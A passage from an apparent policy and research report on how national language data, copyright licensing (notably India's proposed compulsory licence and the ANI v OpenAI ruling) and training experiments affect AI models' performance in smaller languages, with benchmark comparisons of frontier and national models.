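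The larger flow of data may come from ordinary use. Raghavan said that when people question a foreign chatbot, their data leaves the country and helps improve the foreign model. India is "exporting data and importing intelligence", he said, as it once exported cotton and imported cloth. He has a competing product to sell and somewhat overstates this, because ChatGPT users can switch off training on their conversations and OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data by default. But he is right that the chats are valuable. They show what Indians ask for and how they mix languages, which books and newspapers can't, and foreign labs get them without any agreement with the government.

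Much useful data is too private to publish. In October 2026 the IT ministry released a handbook on sharing data for AI training while protecting privacy, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026). If organisations adopt it, builders might train on records that will never appear on AIKosh.

### The proposed licence for copyrighted works

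On 8 December 2025 India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade published a working paper, *One Nation, One Licence, One Payment*. Its committee rejected both the free exception for AI training that big technology companies wanted and the voluntary licensing that creators preferred, according to EU IP Helpdesk's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025).

The committee proposed a compulsory licence instead. A developer with lawful access to a work, such as a book it had bought, could train on it without asking, and the owner couldn't opt out. The developer would owe nothing until it sold a product based on the model. It would then pay a share of its revenue to a new central body, which would pass the money to rightsholders who had registered their works. The plan also includes royalties for past use, according to BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India*. *India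 proposes “One Nation One License One Payment”* (2025), by the European digital policy group Open Future, called the plan probably the most comprehensive attempt by any government to pay creators for AI training.

Broadcasters can pay for music under a compulsory licence because they know what they play and who owns it, but an AI developer trains on works by millions of people, many of whom it can't identify. Storyboard18 reported that the committee recognised this problem when it discussed broadcasting licences. The design's single payment avoids millions of negotiations, and linking it to revenue lets startups train first and pay later.

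Critics objected to the plan for several reasons. Obhan, in *India AI copyright paper*, questioned why giving private companies access to training data should count as a major public interest. An opinion article in Deccan Herald argued that the committee seemed to have no representatives of creators or AI developers. The article favoured letting owners of public web pages opt out and leaving other data to commercial deals. *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments* pointed out that the government had changed its mind. In February 2024 the commerce ministry had considered existing law adequate and said that developers needed permission for commercial use beyond the law's exceptions.

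The strongest objection is that a novelist who doesn't want her books in a model could not refuse. The committee's best answer is that she probably can't enforce a refusal now, and would at least be paid. The amount, which may matter more to writers than the principle, would depend on the royalty rate and how the central body divides the money.

The proposal has stalled. The committee promised a second paper by February 2026 but hadn't prepared it by October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

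On 24 July 2026 the Delhi High Court refused to restrain ChatGPT in a suit that the news agency ANI had brought against OpenAI for using its articles. Justice Amit Bansal's interim order treated training on such material as "fair dealing", an exception to copyright, as Kishor (2026) reported in *OpenAI can use copyrighted content to train ChatGPT*. The court also thought that developing language models would become uneconomic if it required licences from many sources, according to Thyagarajan in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*. The committee's single licence was meant to avoid the cost of many separate licences, but the court's reasoning would let developers train for free.

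The Hindustan Times opinion article *No news content for AI-training without licences* (2026) warned developers not to rely on an interim order. But if the final judgment confirms that order, rightsholders will probably get no royalties unless Parliament passes a law.

### How compulsory payment differs from a gift or a refusal

Iceland's writers gave their manuscripts by agreement, and Te Hiku refused to sell its recordings. Under the Indian proposal, authors would be paid but couldn't refuse. They also couldn't set conditions such as Te Hiku's ban on surveillance or require protections such as Iceland's shuffled fragments.

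A compulsory licence would let foreign developers such as OpenAI train on Indian books on the same terms as domestic ones such as Sarvam. The government couldn't reserve the books for Indian models or offer them to one lab in exchange for something else. India would lose that leverage, as Iceland did, but its rightsholders would get paid.

The licence also wouldn't make a model better at Tamil by itself. A developer would have legal permission to use the text, but would still have to obtain it, clean it and decide to use it. Iceland's programme did much of that work for the labs. The licence would cover only works that the developer can lawfully access, so an owner could still make a text hard to get by keeping it behind a paywall or never digitising it.

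### What a small country cannot copy

India's advantage comes more from its size than from its government's effort. The Mission's full budget is about 17 cents per person a year, while Iceland's steering group asked for about $6 per person a year for its language programme. The two budgets cover different things, but Iceland is clearly not underspending by comparison. It has so few speakers that even a high rate per person pays for very little computing.

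A large population also gives foreign companies their own reasons to improve their support for local languages. India has 1.4 billion people, and Raghavan says many Indians are proud of being ChatGPT's largest group of users. OpenAI can expect to earn back the cost of better Hindi, whereas Iceland had to send its president to ask for better Icelandic. PIB also lists a $15 billion Google AI hub and an $8.3 billion Amazon data centre, which give the government more than language to discuss with both companies.

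Bargaining power matters most for the royalty plan. A foreign lab might pay a share of its revenue to stay in India, but it would lose little by leaving Iceland. Even if it stayed and every Icelandic speaker paid $20 a month for a chatbot, a 1% royalty on that revenue would raise about $840,000 a year, less than half of what the steering group wanted for the language programme.

India has 22 officially recognised languages, several with tens of millions of speakers, so one model can serve many large markets and spread its cost among them. Training on one language can also improve a model in related ones, as the Swedish team expected with the Nordic languages. Iceland can share those benefits only by joining projects such as TrustLLM. India could also choose among 506 proposals, so it had others to turn to if its first choices failed, while Iceland has few obvious alternatives to Miðeind.

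A small country could still copy the terms of the Sarvam deal. If Iceland paid Miðeind to adapt an open-weight model, it could ask in return for published weights, the right to use the model in public services and a small share of the company.

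## What training experiments show about adding national data

Researchers can isolate what national texts contribute by training copies of a model that differ only in their training data. Norway ran such an experiment because its government was designing a scheme to pay writers and publishers.

### Norway's test of books and newspapers

In late 2023 Norwegian rightsholders asked the government for compensation if AI developers trained on their works. The culture ministry told the National Library to measure what those works add to a language model. The library and two universities trained 17 models with 7 billion parameters each. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reported the results.

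The team built two collections. The smaller held about 40 billion words of web text, public documents and other freely usable material. The larger added 27 billion words of copyrighted books and newspapers, plus about 15 billion words of other text, much of it foreign-language text or computer code, to keep the mix of languages the same. Each model trained on roughly 260 billion tokens, or about three passes through the smaller collection or two through the larger.

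The researchers made this comparison once with models trained from scratch and once with copies of Mistral 7B, an open-weight model trained mainly on English. The table gives scores out of 100 for five of the nine skills, and the total for all nine.

| Skill in Norwegian | From nothing, without copyrighted works | From nothing, with them | Mistral as released | Mistral adapted without them | Mistral adapted with them |
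|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar and idiom | 38.3 | 47.6 | 31.5 | 49.5 | 48.5 |
| Summarising | 32.5 | 41.0 | 10.1 | 35.9 | 36.1 |
| Common sense | 39.9 | 41.3 | 36.0 | 48.0 | 49.3 |
| World knowledge | 41.1 | 43.4 | 58.9 | 53.3 | 51.5 |
| Reading comprehension | 38.0 | 39.4 | 56.7 | 52.5 | 52.8 |
| Total for nine skills | 414.0 | 441.8 | 448.0 | 480.3 | 483.0 |

The copyrighted works raised the total by 6.7% when the models were trained from scratch, but by only 0.6% when they started from Mistral. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that either Mistral had already learned from so much text that more of it helped little, or its undisclosed training data already contained similar material. They regretted not using a fully open model, whose training data they could have checked.

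A frontier lab is probably closer to the Mistral case, since its models learn from trillions of other tokens. Norwegian text could still help it, because adapting Mistral with the freely usable collection raised the total by 7%. Adding the copyrighted works then brought almost no further gain.

The team also took the model it had trained from scratch without copyrighted works and trained it for another 10,000 steps on each type of text separately. Newspapers raised the total score by 6.4% and non-fiction books by 3.2%, while fiction lowered it by 1.4%. The ranking is more reliable than the size of each effect, because the researchers compared these models with one that got no further training. Fiction did make the model's writing more varied, and the tests didn't measure storytelling. Still, these results suggest that the novels Iceland worked hard to obtain may have done less for a model's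 test scores than newspapers would have.

The results made some rightsholders less willing to share, and they demanded a new reading of older agreements. The library could no longer publish even the models it had trained without the restricted works. The team removed about a billion words of newspaper text and trained replacement models, which performed about as well as the originals.

### Local knowledge and fluency gain more than reasoning

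Adding Norwegian text to Mistral's training more than tripled its summarising score and raised its grammar and idiom score by 18 points. But the model got worse at reading comprehension and at questions about the world, including general science and quizzes from Norway's national broadcaster.

*Why We Build Local Large Language Models* (Saito, Mizuki and colleagues, 2024), a study in Japan, separates these abilities more clearly. It compares 35 existing models on 19 tests in Japanese and English. Models that did well in English at maths, coding and academic subjects nearly always did well at them in Japanese, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. Scores on questions about Japan and on translation into Japanese instead rose with the computation used to train the models on Japanese text (a correlation of 0.78), and hardly at all with the computation used to train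 them on English (0.16).

The survey compared finished models that differed in more than their training text, so it can't prove that Japanese text caused the difference. Several of the Japanese tests are also translations of the English ones, which may make maths and coding skills look more universal across languages than they are.

Stronger evidence on local knowledge comes from Linköping University, AI Sweden's partner in TrustLLM. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a 572-million-parameter model trained on 187 billion tokens of English and code, and continued its training on 60.5 billion tokens of Persian. They trained a second copy of the original model on the same Persian text after deleting every sentence that mentioned the subjects of 500 chosen facts, which removed about 8.5% of the text.

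Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about those facts, asked in Persian, fell from 46.6% to 32.4%. When the researchers deleted a similar amount of text at random but kept the relevant sentences, accuracy was 47.2%. Before any training on Persian, the English model scored 26%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. The model therefore learned most of these facts from particular Persian sentences, and the volume of Persian text mattered little.

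Much of what the model knew in English didn't carry over to Persian. With the Persian sentences gone, it could still answer correctly in Persian on 41.5% of the globally known facts it got right in English, but on only 25% of those about Iranian and Persian subjects. The typical Persian subject appeared 284 times in the English training text, compared with about 196,000 times for a globally known one. At that rate, adding more English text would have taught the model about Iran very slowly.

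In *Towards Open Foundation Language Model and Corpus for Macedonian* (2025), researchers continued training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on Macedonian text. The model improved mostly on tests of factual recall and showed no significant gain in skills such as reading comprehension. Training it on Macedonian instructions then added about 2 points on average.

Reasoning does improve when the language is the obstacle. *BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a Microsoft lab, adapted Google's open-weight Gemma 3 to Chichewa, the main local language of Malawi. The 4-billion-parameter version's score on maths problems in Chichewa rose from 17% to 32%, presumably because it understood more of the questions. But when the 12-billion-parameter version was adapted to Māori, its maths score fell from 58% to 52%. That model could apparently already read the problems, and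 training on more Māori text didn't improve its arithmetic.

### How much text a language needs

Experiments with Chichewa show that a small amount of text can help. The training mixture held about 433 million tokens, in equal parts Chichewa web text, English text machine-translated into Chichewa, and English. The Chichewa web text was about a fiftieth of what Iceland supplied. In a separate comparison, raw web text raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average score from 39.95 to 48.77, and the full recipe, with cleaned and translated text, raised it to 51.82.

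The Māori model also relied on web text and machine translation. A large technology company improved a model's Māori even though Te Hiku had refused to sell its recordings.

Zamir and colleagues sort languages by the number of words available in a cleaned web collection. Below 5 million words, they recommend translating questions into English and the answers back. Between 5 million and 2 billion, they recommend continued pre-training. Above 2 billion, they expect lighter adaptation to close most of the remaining gap. The 4 billion words that Iceland supplied would alone put Icelandic in the last group, so a lab should expect a smaller gain from Icelandic data than from a similar effort in Chichewa.

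Whether a model improves can depend on the quality of the added text. In *AQL-Lite*, Boukhalfa, Bouache and Dahmane (2026) trained the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on different sets of a billion Arabic tokens, keeping everything else the same. Training on raw web text produced no improvement over the original model, while training on filtered text led to scores 3.5 points higher than training on raw text. Their filters kept about a quarter of an 885-billion-token crawl.

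The filters also removed all text they classified as dialect. Tests of standard Arabic can't measure how much this hurt performance on dialect, and a government whose citizens write in dialect might want a different filter.

An experiment with Portuguese supports the same conclusion. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) trained several models of 1.5 billion parameters on 46 billion tokens each. The model trained on educational and synthetic text scored 46.0% on a test of choosing a sensible continuation, compared with 38.3% for the model trained on non-educational text.

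A national collection needs web text as well as books and government reports. *PashtoCorp* (2026) removed one source at a time from a Pashto collection and retrained a small model each time. Removing web text reduced the model's ability to predict unseen Pashto the most. Books and government reports made up only 0.6% of the documents but supplied 35% of the distinct words.

**Repetition.** Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, and fitted a formula for what it is worth to train on the same text several times. If a developer has U tokens of distinct text and trains on D tokens in all, with D larger than U, the result is worth this many tokens of fresh text:

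U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ]

λ sets how quickly repetition loses its value. If λ were 0.5, to take an illustrative value, three passes through a collection would be worth 2.3 times its size in fresh text. Nineteen passes, which Icelandic would need to reach 1% of a training set like Llama 3's, would be worth only 3 times its size. The researchers saw diminishing returns from repetition in their Hindi and Swahili models.

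**Transfer between languages.** A model can also make up for scarce text by learning from related languages. The word for "house" is *hus* in both Swedish and Norwegian, so text in either language trains the model on the same token. A model that has learned from English text what a court does also needs fewer Swedish examples to discuss courts in Swedish.

Longpre and colleagues compared models trained on one language with models whose training was split between two. Training on Swedish improved results in Norwegian and vice versa, and the same was true among Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese. A shared writing system mattered more to this benefit than a shared language family. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages they charted. Urdu and Pashto showed interference with every other language.

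The researchers who built GPT-SW3 were probably right to expect the Nordic languages to support one another. Developers in India may gain less from pooling languages, because many Indian languages use different scripts. Transfer between languages is also hard to plan for in a small project. *Exploring Polyglot Harmony* (2025) could predict it well only for models trained on more than about 25 billion tokens.

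Longpre and colleagues also compared models trained on a language from scratch with models adapted from a multilingual one. At 2 billion parameters, the adapted models performed better until training reached between 144 billion and 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Their fitted formula implies that a model ten times larger would reach that point after about 4.5 times as many tokens. GPT-SW3 trained on about 113 billion Swedish tokens, fewer than even the lower figure. Given these results, the moves by AI Sweden and Singapore's SEA-LION team to adapting open models look sensible.

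### What a model can lose

Catastrophic forgetting, the loss of older skills that TII and the Jais team guarded against, can be severe. *PACUTE* (2026) reports that after a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 was trained further on about 7.4 gigabytes of Filipino text, its score on a multiple-choice test of multi-digit addition fell from 68.7% to between 14% and 18%, which is worse than guessing.

Forgetting happens partly because each training step makes the correct token more likely and lowers the scores of all the others. Korean text contains few English words, so training on it lowers the scores of thousands of English tokens and almost never raises them. In experiments that included Korean, *A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces forgetting to the weights that score tokens absent from the training text.

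Developers who measure only how well a model predicts text can miss damage to its other abilities. In *Specializing Without Forgetting*, Ahuja and Blevins (2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on 25 billion tokens in 32 languages. The model became much better at predicting unseen text in those languages, but its reading comprehension accuracy fell from about 70% to 60%. GPT-SW3's slight lead over Falcon in Swedish was also measured by text prediction, so it may be a poor guide to how well the two models do useful work.

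Several remedies seem to work:

- *Keeping old text in the mixture.* With English included, the Chichewa model's English score hardly changed, at 65.3 compared with 65.2 before.
- *Freezing some layers.* Ahuja and Blevins got reading comprehension back to about 71% by training a separate model for each language family and holding six middle layers fixed. The same approach gave mixed results for translation.
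- *Merging models.* Zamir and colleagues worked out how training had changed the weights of their language-specific model, then added a scaled version of those changes to Gemma's own instruction-trained model. The merged model kept its general skills without further training.

A vocabulary poorly suited to a language wastes computation and capacity, because the model has to use some of its layers to reassemble words split into fragments. Longpre and colleagues found that models learning a single language needed more computation to reach the same quality with a shared multilingual vocabulary than with one built for that language.

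This is difficult to fix at a late stage. *PACUTE* tested randomly splitting about a tenth of the tokens into smaller pieces during the Filipino training, to make the model more aware of how words are built. The resulting model scored 41.0% on tests of Filipino word structure, compared with 44.9% for a copy trained with ordinary splitting and 49.0% for the original model.

A Norwegian result is more encouraging for governments. De la Rosa and colleagues built one vocabulary from the smaller collection and another from the larger, and the two differed by only about 0.001 tokens per word. A country could therefore probably improve a lab's next vocabulary by supplying a sample of ordinary text, without handing over its novels or newspapers.

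### How a lab and a country could test supplied data

Before training a large model, a lab could measure how much a country's texts would improve it by training several small ones:

1. The first copy would use the lab's normal data, including whatever it already had in the national language.
2. The second would also use the supplied texts, with the same total number of tokens.
3. The third would replace the supplied texts with an equal amount of other text in the language, repeated if necessary. Like the random deletions in the Persian study, it would show whether the supplied texts are better or simply more numerous.

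The lab should repeat the comparison at three or more model sizes to see whether the gain shrinks as models grow, and run each at least twice to see how much scores vary by chance. The country should write the tests and keep them secret, with separate scores for grammar, local facts, reading and reasoning. Native speakers should also compare the models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. An English test would show whether training on the national data had made the model worse at English.

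If the lab's web crawl already contained most of the supplied texts, the first two copies would score about the same, and the government would learn that the handover had added little. To measure the value of particular facts, a lab would have to delete text more thoroughly. When Oji and colleagues removed only the Persian sentences that named both a subject and the answer, accuracy fell to 40%, not 32.4%, probably because the model learned the facts from neighbouring sentences.

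The test would be cheap by national standards. The run that adapted Mistral to Norwegian without copyrighted works took 13,800 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At about $1.60 an hour, roughly what Indian suppliers quote before subsidy, that run would cost about $22,000. Three runs of that size would cost about $66,000, compared with the $2 million a year that Iceland's steering group proposed for its language programme.

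No frontier lab appears to have published a training experiment that tests government-supplied text. Zamir and colleagues at Microsoft came close, but they used public web text and a Google model. *ATLAS*, which Google researchers co-wrote, also used public web text. Longpre and colleagues noted in 2025 that, among the leading developers' own reports, only the Llama 3 report discussed how training scales across languages, and it did so briefly.

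AI labs have reasons not to publish how much national data improves their models. Publishing would give competitors information about their data mixtures. Evidence of a large gain would strengthen rightsholders' demands, as it did in Norway, and evidence of a small gain would discourage governments from giving labs data.

A government with unpublished texts could offer a tenth of them and make the rest conditional on seeing the results.

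A government could also run the test itself on a fully open model, where it can search the training data for copies of its own texts. The result would apply only loosely to a closed lab's model, but the government would not lose any bargaining power. Sweden's SE.LLMA project may produce the first public result.

### Why the results may differ at the frontier

Most of the models in these experiments have between 0.6 billion and 12 billion parameters. DeepSeek V3, an open-weight Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to figures compiled by Lu and colleagues. Even the 70-billion-parameter SEA-LION, which the Singapore team adapted from Llama with 200 billion tokens, is about a tenth the size of DeepSeek V3.

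The benefit seems to fall as the starting model gets stronger. Continued pre-training raised the average Chichewa score by 11.9 points at 4 billion parameters and by 6.6 points at 12 billion, and the Māori gains fell from 11.7 to 6.9. But the pattern doesn't hold at every size, since the 1-billion-parameter models gained only about 7 points in each language. Longpre and colleagues also found that larger models lose less by covering many languages, which reduces the need for a specialised alternative to a frontier model.

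Local facts may be an exception. Llama 3 was trained on about 80 times as much text as the English model in the Persian study. If Persian subjects appeared at the same rate, the typical one would appear about 23,000 times, still only about an eighth as often as a globally known subject did in the smaller model's training data. Oji and colleagues also cite work in which larger models recalled more facts but were not much better at transferring them between languages. If that holds for frontier models, a lab would gain more from local newspapers and newly scanned archives than from another billion words of ordinary web text.

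## How national and frontier models score in local languages

Frontier models outscore national models by a wide margin on most of the tests given to both. It is much harder to tell whether supplying data to a foreign lab, as Iceland did, has improved the lab's models' scores in the country's language.

### What the 2026 results show

WMT is a yearly machine translation contest in which entrants translate the same texts. The latest round's target languages include Icelandic, Estonian and, for the first time, Northern Sámi (WMT, 2026). *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports how one AI judge ranked the entries in each language. It consistently ranked GPT-5.5 and two other strong general-purpose systems near the top and small open models, including one from OpenAI, near the bottom. The ranking used no human scores, and AI judges have been badly wrong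 about translations before.

In May 2026 Údarás na Gaeltachta, the development agency for Ireland's Irish-speaking districts, launched a public leaderboard of AI models in Irish with two universities and independent researchers. In June Google's Gemini 3 Flash led, ahead of the larger Gemini 3 Pro, according to the agency's *Irish-language AI leaderboard adds four new models, including Claude Opus 4.8* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from second to sixth within a month as new models joined. The best open model, GLM 5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, ranked above several widely used commercial models. A country that wants to run its own assistant in Irish can therefore start from a free model that handles the language fairly well.

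Frontier models can also solve maths problems written in Icelandic. *Icelandic Math Eval* (Einarsson, Haraldsson and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,027 problems from Icelandic mathematics competitions held between 1984 and 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 solved 81–93% of them, though accuracy dropped to 43% on the hardest. This fits the Japanese finding that mathematical skill carries over between languages. But it is poor evidence about the value of Icelandic training data, because a model that learned mathematics in other languages needs only enough Icelandic to read the problems.

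### People's ratings of translations in 2025

The 2025 round of WMT is better evidence because people scored the translations. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) compares 60 systems on texts that included news, stories, speech transcripts and social media posts. The texts were mostly recent, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training, and were chosen for difficulty where possible. For most languages, the judges marked each error as minor or major, then rated the passage from 0 to 100. They rated a professional human translation in the same way.

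The table gives average ratings for translations from English. Different people judged each language, so the scores are comparable only within a column.

| Translator | Icelandic | Estonian | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human professional | 87.5 | 83.1 | 78.5 | 92.6 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 77.6 | 78.8 | 60.6 | 94.9 | 83.8 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 68.0 | 72.2 | 77.0 | 82.8 | 84.0 |
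| Claude 4 (Anthropic) | 47.8 | 53.0 | 55.7 | 83.2 | 86.9 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT (Tencent) | 63.2 | 70.3 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 88.2 |

Icelandic was one of the languages in which the human clearly beat every machine. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second. Erlendur, a system from Miðeind, came third with a score of 68.3, statistically level with GPT-4.1. Miðeind had worked with OpenAI on Icelandic.

Erlendur, described in *Miðeind at WMT25 General Machine Translation Task and Terminology Translation Task* (Ingólfsdóttir, Jónsson and colleagues, 2025), is a set of Icelandic tools wrapped around a foreign model. The foreign model first picks out key terms and idioms in the English text. The system looks up words in an English–Icelandic dictionary and a list of official place names, then adds what it finds to the translation instructions. Miðeind's own grammar checker corrects the result, mostly wrong word endings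 and odd prepositions. Miðeind did not train the foreign model further.

That model was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Miðeind found better at Icelandic than the newer Claude 4. After the contest's preliminary results came out, the company switched to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Miðeind had spent years helping OpenAI with Icelandic, yet it twice chose another lab's model for its own translation service. Price may have played a part, but these choices don't suggest that Miðeind considered OpenAI's models decisively better at Icelandic.

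Erlendur scored 20 points more than Claude 4, but some of that lead comes from the better Icelandic of the older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The contest didn't test Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone, so its results don't show how much the dictionary and grammar checker contributed.

Open models did much worse unless someone had adapted them. Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 16.5 in Icelandic, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 10.5. TowerPlus-9B, a model of similar size that the Portuguese company Unbabel specialised for translation, scored 57.4, beating Claude 4. AMI, apparently an entry from Iceland's Árni Magnússon Institute, scored 39.9. Adaptation clearly helps in a language as small as Icelandic, though the best-rated open model, Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT, was 14 points behind Gemini.

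### A Swedish model on the Icelandic leaderboard

Miðeind also keeps a leaderboard of six Icelandic tests. In the results stored in June 2025, the best closed model averaged 82.6 out of 100, and the next two averaged about 80. An entry with 20.9 billion parameters averaged 28.1. It is almost certainly the version of AI Sweden's GPT-SW3 trained to follow instructions, because its design and size match that model and four smaller entries match the rest of the GPT-SW3 family.

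The breakdown in Miðeind's *Icelandic LLM leaderboard* is more informative than the average score. The table compares the Swedish model with the top-ranked model and with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that has no known special training in Icelandic.

| Icelandic test | Best closed model | GPT-SW3 (probable) | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the word that fits a blank | 92.8 | 49.8 | 51.9 | 50 |
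| Spotting a grammatical error | 71.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50 |
| Inflecting adjectives and nouns | 90.8 | 17.7 | 17.3 | – |
| Reading comprehension | 93.9 | 18.0 | 59.4 | 25 |
| School science | 93.9 | 22.5 | 33.9 | about 25 |
| Icelandic history and culture | 52.7 | 10.4 | 4.7 | – |
| Average | 82.6 | 28.1 | 36.2 | – |

GPT-SW3 scored no better than chance on the two tests with two possible answers. It scored below chance on reading comprehension, which usually means that a model isn't answering in the required format. Miðeind warns that models without instruction training may score poorly for this reason. Three such models on the list, with 7.5 to 33 billion parameters, had average scores between 25.6 and 28.5. GPT-SW3 had some instruction training, but mostly on English examples and machine translations of them.

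The leaderboard may therefore underrate GPT-SW3's Icelandic. That wouldn't matter to a user who wants a document summarised, though, because a model that can't follow the request is no use as an assistant.

GPT-SW3 was trained on about as much Icelandic as OpenAI received. Icelandic made up 2.7% of GPT-SW3's mix of about 320 billion tokens, or 8.6 billion tokens, and Iceland's 4 billion words come to roughly 8 billion tokens. Yet GPT-SW3 failed nearly every test, while GPT-4.1 translated into Icelandic about as well as Miðeind's specialised system.

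This implies that a few billion words of Icelandic aren't enough to make a good Icelandic assistant. Most of the difference must come from the frontier model's size, its trillions of tokens in other languages and its much more thorough post-training. The Icelandic text may still have helped OpenAI. A stronger model may learn more from the same page, and Iceland's collection was probably cleaner than the Swedish team's, which contained repeated texts and a lot of web material.

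GPT-SW3's one relative success fits that interpretation. It scored 10.4 on Icelandic history and culture, about twice the Llama model's score. Its greater size may explain some of the gap, but the result is also what one would expect from the Persian experiment, since facts about a small country come mainly from texts in its language.

### Did Iceland's data give it better scores?

Estonian is the closest available comparison. Like Icelandic, it is a small language with complicated word endings, though it has about three times as many speakers, and the same contest covered both in the same year. Estonia opened its national corpus to Meta in early 2025, but GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came out that spring, probably too soon to benefit. Iceland's ministry, by contrast, says OpenAI had used Icelandic data in every model since GPT-4 Turbo.

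GPT-4.1 did not do better against its rivals in Icelandic than in Estonian, as it should have if the Icelandic data had given OpenAI a lasting advantage. It trailed Gemini by 9.6 points in Icelandic and 6.6 in Estonian. Its lead over Claude 4 was practically the same in both languages, at 20.2 points in Icelandic and 19.2 in Estonian. Google's models were also ahead of OpenAI's on the Irish leaderboard in 2026, so Gemini's lead over GPT-4.1 in Icelandic seems to reflect Google's general strength in small languages.

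Iceland published most of its collections under open licences, so Google and Anthropic could have trained on them too. If they did, the data would have improved every lab's Icelandic, and comparing the labs would not show its effect. Comparing languages might, but all three models fell further short of the human translator in Icelandic than in Estonian. Gemini fell short by 9.9 points in Icelandic and 4.3 in Estonian, and GPT-4.1 by 19.5 and 10.9. Icelandic would probably lag anyway because it has fewer speakers and less text on the web, so the shortfall might have been larger without Iceland's programme.

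Comparing progress would give stronger evidence than comparing levels, but WMT didn't test Estonian in 2024. In Icelandic that year, the human translation scored 93.1, the best machine translation 84.9 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 81.9. The best machine translation was 8.2 points behind the human one in 2024 and 9.9 points behind in 2025, when the organisers deliberately chose harder texts. Estonian and Icelandic were both in the 2026 contest, so a comparison over two years is now possible, although the rating method has changed again.

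No one appears to have shown a benefit specific to OpenAI, and a general benefit remains plausible but unmeasured. A government that wants better Icelandic or Estonian in every lab's models can accept this, since openly published text may help all the labs. This is more discouraging for a government that hopes to trade exclusive data for an advantage, because the trade seems to have produced no visible gain over Google's model.

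### Arabic and the Indian languages

The systems had to translate English texts into Egyptian Arabic, the everyday speech of Egypt, but most produced the formal Arabic used in newspapers. GPT-4.1 scored within 1.5 points of the human translator. Gemini, the best system in most languages, was 18 points behind, and nine systems scored below 4 out of 100.

These results partly support the Gulf developers' argument that foreign labs neglect the dialects, but also weaken it, because one American lab had nearly solved the problem for this dialect. The judges rated 18 systems, none of them from the Gulf, so the contest can't show whether Falcon or Jais would have done better. TII's comparison of its Falcon model with Llama models twice its size is a weaker test, since Llama was never the strongest foreign option. On this evidence Abu Dhabi had a sound reason to choose OpenAI for government work,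 although results may differ for Emirati Arabic, which is a different dialect.

The results for Bhojpuri, which tens of millions of people speak in northern India and Nepal, are more surprising. Developers regard the language as short of text, yet Gemini outscored the human translator by 94.9 to 92.6. Algharb, a Chinese system, scored 91.1. COILD-BHO, which its developers apparently built only for Bhojpuri, scored 68.7, below both GPT-4.1 and an older open translation model from Meta.

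The contest published only automatic scores for its Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Kannada translations, with no human ratings, and automatic scores were least reliable where languages and dialects are easy to confuse. Sarvam's results in general knowledge and mathematics can't replace human ratings, because they measure abilities that carry over between languages. India's mission has therefore paid for models in 22 languages with little independent evidence of how they compare with Gemini in any of them. A human-rated test on fresh texts in each language would cost very little compared with the ₹9.9 billion award to BharatGen.

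### Swedish and Europe's public models

A second WMT exercise, described in *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), tested reasoning and writing in 30 languages, including Swedish. The organisers used puzzles from the International Linguistics Olympiad, in which a solver works out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few translated phrases. They posed the same puzzles in 15 languages and scored each model out of 100.

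On questions in Swedish, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 35.5, Claude 4 scored 28.4 and GPT-4.1 scored 22.7. EuroLLM is a family of open models that European universities and companies trained for the EU's languages. Its 22-billion-parameter version scored 6.7 in Swedish and 4.9 in Estonian, and its 9-billion-parameter version did no better. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which was not designed specifically for Swedish, scored 11.3 in Swedish.

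EuroLLM's weakness again seems to come as much from post-training as from limited language ability. The organisers left it out of the human ratings for summarising because it often copied the source reviews instead of summarising them. In translation, which depends less on following complicated instructions, its larger version scored 47.2 into Estonian, not far below Claude 4's 53.0.

GPT-SW3 wasn't in this exercise, but elsewhere it did best at predicting Swedish text and at Danish grammar. The Nordic and European models thus do best on tasks that require only fluency and worst on tasks that require carrying out a user's request. That is a reason for Sweden's new project to devote much of its effort to Swedish instructions and human ratings, which the first project neglected.

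### Where a local system wins

Chinese systems beat the American ones at translating into Chinese. Algharb scored 88.4 and Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT 88.2, ahead of Claude 4 at 86.9 and about 4 points ahead of Gemini and GPT-4.1. The human translator scored 82.1. Tencent's model competed in the class for open models with fewer than 20 billion parameters.

Algharb's developers had specialised a strong model for translation, and this seems to have mattered more than native knowledge of Chinese. Algharb was also level with Gemini in Ukrainian and second among machine systems in Bhojpuri. Its developers could also draw on Chinese laboratories close to the frontier and one of the largest bodies of text in the world. Local teams without those advantages scored lower than Gemini. The Russian company Yandex scored 72.0 in Russian against Gemini's 83.4, and Charles University in Prague scored 71.0 in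 Czech against 88.7.

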